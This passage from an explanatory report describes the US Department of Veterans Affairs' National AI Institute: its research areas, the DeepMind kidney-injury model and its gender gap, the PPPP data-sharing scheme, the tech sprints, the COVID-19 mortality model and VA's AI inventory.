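The institute began by choosing areas of AI research, surveying VA's existing AI studies and running a competition for outside teams. In 2020 it also helped build a model that predicted deaths from COVID-19. Alterovitz promoted a faster way to give companies data, citing a slow negotiation with DeepMind over a model of kidney injury. One app from the competition gained access to veterans' live records, but there is no public sign that any of the early projects became part of routine care.

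### The research areas

Health Data Management reported that the institute launched in December 2019 with four research areas: deep learning, explainable AI, privacy-preserving AI and "AI for multi-scale time series". According to Nextgov, Alterovitz listed a fifth, trustworthy AI, in January 2020, almost a year before the White House order on the subject.

Defense Media Network's *VA Research* illustrates the areas with examples from health care. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of computation on large numbers of cases. Alterovitz thought it suited VA's "noisy" data, such as scans and doctors' notes with typing errors. His main example was the kidney model.

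Explainable AI shows users how it reached a result. Akbar Waljee, a gastroenterologist at VA's Ann Arbor hospital, helped build a model that predicts flare-ups of inflammatory bowel disease from patients' histories and common blood tests. Some of the drugs that prevent flare-ups take two to three months to work, so doctors need early warning. The model was right about 80% of the time, but Waljee expected some colleagues to ask how anyone could know why it had made a prediction. An explainable model would list the decision points that led to the prediction.

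Privacy-preserving AI analyzes medical records without exposing the patients. One technique, homomorphic encryption, lets software calculate on encrypted data. VA could send a company encrypted test results, the company's software could compute a risk score without decrypting them, and only VA could read the score. Alterovitz told FedHealthIT that methods that hide the underlying data were still slow but could "open new avenues" in the longer term.

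Multiscale analysis combines information about things of very different sizes, such as molecules and organs, or about different lengths of time. A model might use one laboratory result to predict a patient's condition over the following months. The example for trustworthy AI was researchers' finding that an algorithm used by major US hospitals underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

These examples show what the institute wanted to encourage more than they show what it had done. Waljee's team worked at a VA research centre in Ann Arbor, and its co-director, Wyndy Wiitala, spoke of collaboration with others as still to come.

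### The kidney-injury model

The kidney model was also older than the institute. VA announced the partnership with DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, in 2018, the year before it hired Alterovitz. DeepMind was to analyse past medical records with identities removed. VA hoped similar methods would later predict other kinds of deterioration in hospital patients.

The researchers published their results in *Nature* in 2019. They used the records of 703,782 adults from 172 inpatient and 1,062 outpatient sites, and their model kept updating each patient's risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. It predicted 90.2% of the most severe cases, those that went on to require dialysis, but only 55.8% of all kidney injury episodes in hospital.

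It also gave two false alerts for every true one. Nearly half of the false alerts came during stays in which the patient had a kidney injury at some point, so many of them were timing errors.

Only 6.38% of the patients were women, and the researchers acknowledged that the model did worse for them, as Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* noted. To investigate this, a University of Michigan team rebuilt parts of the model in 2022 and tested it on 278,813 VA hospitalisations and 165,359 at the university's own hospitals, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. The model performed worse for women in both groups.

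The area under the curve shows the size of the gap most clearly. It measures the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the most severe injuries, Fierce Biotech reported about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women.

The Michigan team then extended the model with data from its own patients, who included many more women. This largely closed the gap between men and women at Michigan, but the gap widened slightly among veterans, to just under 0.83 for men and about 0.69 for women. The researchers also compared similar women at the two health systems and still found a difference. They suspected that VA treats its female patients differently from its male ones, in which case adding more women's records would not be enough to fix the model.

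Google objected to the test. Its researcher Alan Karthikesalingam said the Michigan team had assessed the weaker of two designs, Fischer (2022) reported in *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women*. The team had chosen that design because VA's computers had limited capacity. The objection is fair about the size of the gap, but the limited capacity also suggests that VA would have struggled to run the better design.

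VA had planned a clinical trial of the model at its Palo Alto hospitals. In December 2022, Fischer described the trial's status as unclear. The model was not in widespread use at the time, and VA said it was still studying "various approaches".

Later research on other models shows why a good score may not be enough for use on a ward. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, published in 2026, simulated continuous monitoring with data from 157,323 hospital admissions. The model that scored highest on a single prediction had the worst alert burden. Staff would have had to check between 17.6 and 564 alerts for each true case, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 for a lower-scoring model.

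### A faster route to data

If VA had finished its two-year negotiation with DeepMind when it announced the partnership, the talks must have begun around 2016. Alterovitz used the delay to argue for two related schemes he had already set out in September 2019.

He called the first an "AI-able data ecosystem". Federal agencies already published open data that developers could turn into apps. *Collaborative AI Research and Development in Government* (Alterovitz, 2019) proposed that agencies also create new datasets for particular competitions and improve them as the teams found problems. In return, companies would share their results and make their tools usable by others, and a neutral "honest broker" could test them. All of this was voluntary. He told MeriTalk that the incentive for agencies was that they would "get AI models that work for their data".

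The first such collection of data came from his earlier Health Tech Sprint and was for matching patients to clinical trials. It had three linked datasets, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which later used them in its own competition. Cancer professionals had produced a second version of one dataset, so teams could compare their software's matches with the experts'.

The second scheme, Parallel Pathways for Potential Partnerships (PPPP), changed the order in which VA and a company did things. In his slides, Alterovitz compared the old approach to going straight from a blind date to marriage, because the partners committed with high expectations but without knowing each other.

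| Stage | Traditional route | PPPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiate a research agreement before the company has any data | Give the company a small dataset in the format of the real one |
| 2 | Hand over the large dataset | Build a tool in a 90-day sprint |
| 3 | Build and test the tool | Refine the tool and the problem it is meant to solve |
| 4 | Consider a contract | Agree on access to the large dataset and apply the finished tool to it |
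| 5 | | Consider a contract |

The company could build its tool while work on the larger agreement continued. If the agreement took two years and the tool took three months, this would save only three months, taking 24 months instead of the 27 needed by the traditional route.

The greater benefit is that VA can see a tool working before it commits to a long negotiation, and companies whose tools fail lose only a few months.

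A sample of 1,000 patients is enough to check whether software can read VA's records, but far too small to train a model to predict rare events. If the sample had the same mix of patients as DeepMind's, it would include about 64 women, few of whom would have a severe kidney injury.

### The first AI Tech Sprint

The institute tried out these ideas in its first AI Tech Sprint, which it ran with the Department of Commerce in 2019. More than ten teams took part, most from software and health care companies. About half a dozen showed their work at a "demo day" at the Census Bureau that December, according to a VA blog post copied in LittleSis' *Prize winner*.

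The overall winner was Composite Apps, a digital consulting company. Its product, CURA Patient, shares a patient's care plan with the family, doctors and insurers. Alterovitz said patients could also photograph the day's pills, and the software would point out any that were missing. The sprint approach won a Government Innovation Award in 2019 as a new way of working with outsiders, though no one had yet measured whether the tools helped patients.

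The best-documented entry is the Clinical Trial Selector, built by three high school students from Virginia: Ethan Ocasio, Neeyanth Kopparapu and Shreeja Kikkisetti. They belonged to the Girls Computing League and were the only students in the sprint. WTOP's *Fairfax Co. high school students develop app geared toward veterans* (2019) reported that they spent about six months on the app, twice the length Alterovitz's slides give for the sprint.

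The app takes a patient's laboratory results, diagnosis and demographic details from VA and from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. It uses language-processing software to extract the relevant facts, then searches the National Cancer Institute's database for matching trials. The patient sees a list of trials and can discuss them with a doctor, according to *Meet the students trying to simplify clinical trial recruitment for veterans* in Healthcare IT News.

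The students received an honourable mention in the sprint. GovForum reported that their app and CURA Patient also won recognition in a national contest for uses of open data. VA then gave the team "production access", which let the app connect to real records. By February 2021 the app also covered COVID-19 trials, and Alterovitz was presenting its launch in *Leveraging Cloud Computing for AI R&D* as an example of AI run on cloud computers.

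The Clinical Trial Selector is the clearest success among the early projects. Three teenagers got from a competition to VA's live data in about a year, when DeepMind had needed two years for its agreement alone. But their app looks up only the records of the patient using it, whereas DeepMind needed hundreds of thousands of records at once. The project therefore did not test the hardest stage of PPPP, the move to a large dataset. VA does not appear to have published how many veterans used the app or joined a trial through it.

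The institute went on to run more sprints. In January 2022, VA said on the institute's web page that a handbook would help other teams organise their own.

### The privacy objection

Any faster way to get veterans' data is open to objection, because medical records contain some of the most sensitive facts about a person, and veterans gave VA those facts to get treatment, not to help companies develop products. Once a company has a copy of the records, VA can no longer directly control what happens to it.

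Alterovitz's main answer was to share only small subsets of the data. VA could also remove names and other identifying details, as it did with the data it shared with DeepMind. DeepMind's copy was kept in a secure data centre with strict access controls. By 2021 Alterovitz was describing a pilot of the VA Data Commons that would also use de-identified data.

These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. A small dataset exposes fewer people but doesn't lower the risk to each of them. Someone with a rare disease may still be identifiable after names are removed if the record includes their age and home town, and genetic data are especially hard to make anonymous. Synthetic records, which describe invented patients, offer better protection. They would fit the first stage of PPPP, which requires only data "in format of actual data", but a tool built on them would still need testing on real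 patients.

### The COVID-19 model

In 2020 the institute worked with the Washington DC VA Medical Center on a model that estimated a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of catching COVID-19. The data stayed inside VA, so the project did not have to share records with a company.

*Designing COVID-19 mortality predictions to advance clinical outcomes* (Makridis, Strebel and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model worked. The team, which included Alterovitz, trained it on data from 11,097 patients treated between March and early August 2020, of whom 1,294 died. The inputs were age and other personal details, past and current illnesses, blood tests, and vital signs such as oxygen levels. They also tried census data on patients' neighbourhoods, but this added nothing once the model had the individual details.

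They compared several methods and preferred XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can handle missing test results. They then tested it on 1,634 patients from later in August, 128 of whom died. The area under the curve was 0.87, only slightly above the 0.84 for age alone.

The paper itself points this out. Most patients survive, so a model can score well on that measure and still be poor at identifying those who will die. On a stricter measure of how well a model identifies deaths without raising too many false alarms, the full model scored 0.41 and age alone scored 0.17. The blood tests and vital signs accounted for most of the improvement.

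The paper is inconsistent about how many of the deaths the model caught. Its introduction gives 76% and its results section 11%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.40, which combines the share of deaths caught (recall) with the share of warnings that proved right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If recall were 11%, F1 could not exceed 0.20 even if every warning were right, so the recall figure of 76% is more plausible. It implies a precision of about 27%. In the test group, the model would have flagged about 97 of the 128 patients who died, along with about 260 who survived.

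Doctors saw the scores on a dashboard, updated daily, with separate views for primary care and hospital wards. For each patient, it showed which facts had raised or lowered the risk, and by how much. It also listed missing test results so that doctors could order the tests and get a better estimate. The researchers intended the dashboard to support doctors' decisions, not to make them.

At the Washington hospital, doctors could use the model to check for hidden risks before sending a patient home. Defense Media Network described one test on a recovering patient with a kidney disorder. The doctor expected the model to give too much weight to the old illness and predict death, but it took account of the patient's oxygen and blood results and gave a fairly low risk of 0.31.

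One reassuring case can't show that the dashboard improved care, and the paper did not test whether patients did better when their doctors used it. Defense Media Network also wrote that the model outperformed existing ones, but the paper describes the model's area under the curve as "in line with many prior studies". The paper mentions deployment at medical centres across the country in one place, but its conclusion says the team was still piloting the tool with more centres.

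### Counting VA's uses of AI

Besides counting projects in its early survey, the institute planned to look for ways to help researchers with studies already under way in its specialist areas, find them new resources and introduce them to collaborators. VA does not seem to have published the results, so there is no 2019 baseline for measuring later growth.

Later figures come from VA's yearly inventories. The one for 2025 lists 367 uses of AI, up from 227 the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*, described all of them as operating, but the breakdown in MeriTalk shows that most were not:

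| Stage in 2025 | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Deployed | 138 |
| Pilot | 21 |
| In development or being acquired | 136 |
| Retired | 72 |
| Total | 367 |

The number of tools in active use had risen only from 130 to 138. Most of the apparent growth came from tools that VA had not yet deployed and from retired ones that it still listed. Health care accounted for 107 of the 159 deployed and pilot uses.

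VA classed 215 of the 367 as "high-impact", a category that requires extra controls. The VA Office of Inspector General found that VA did not apply the minimum controls to its general chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, which VA leaders compared to search engines. Patients may not know about the AI involved in their care. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Navy veteran Markus Williams refused when a nurse asked whether software could help take notes at an appointment.

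The inventory doesn't measure the institute's success, because many VA offices build or buy AI, and by 2025 the institute shared the coordination of health care AI with the chief AI officer's team. Some of the most important tools are also older than the institute. REACH VET, the suicide-prevention programme, has been running since April 2017, and VA released a new version in 2025 that accounts for additional risks such as military sexual trauma.
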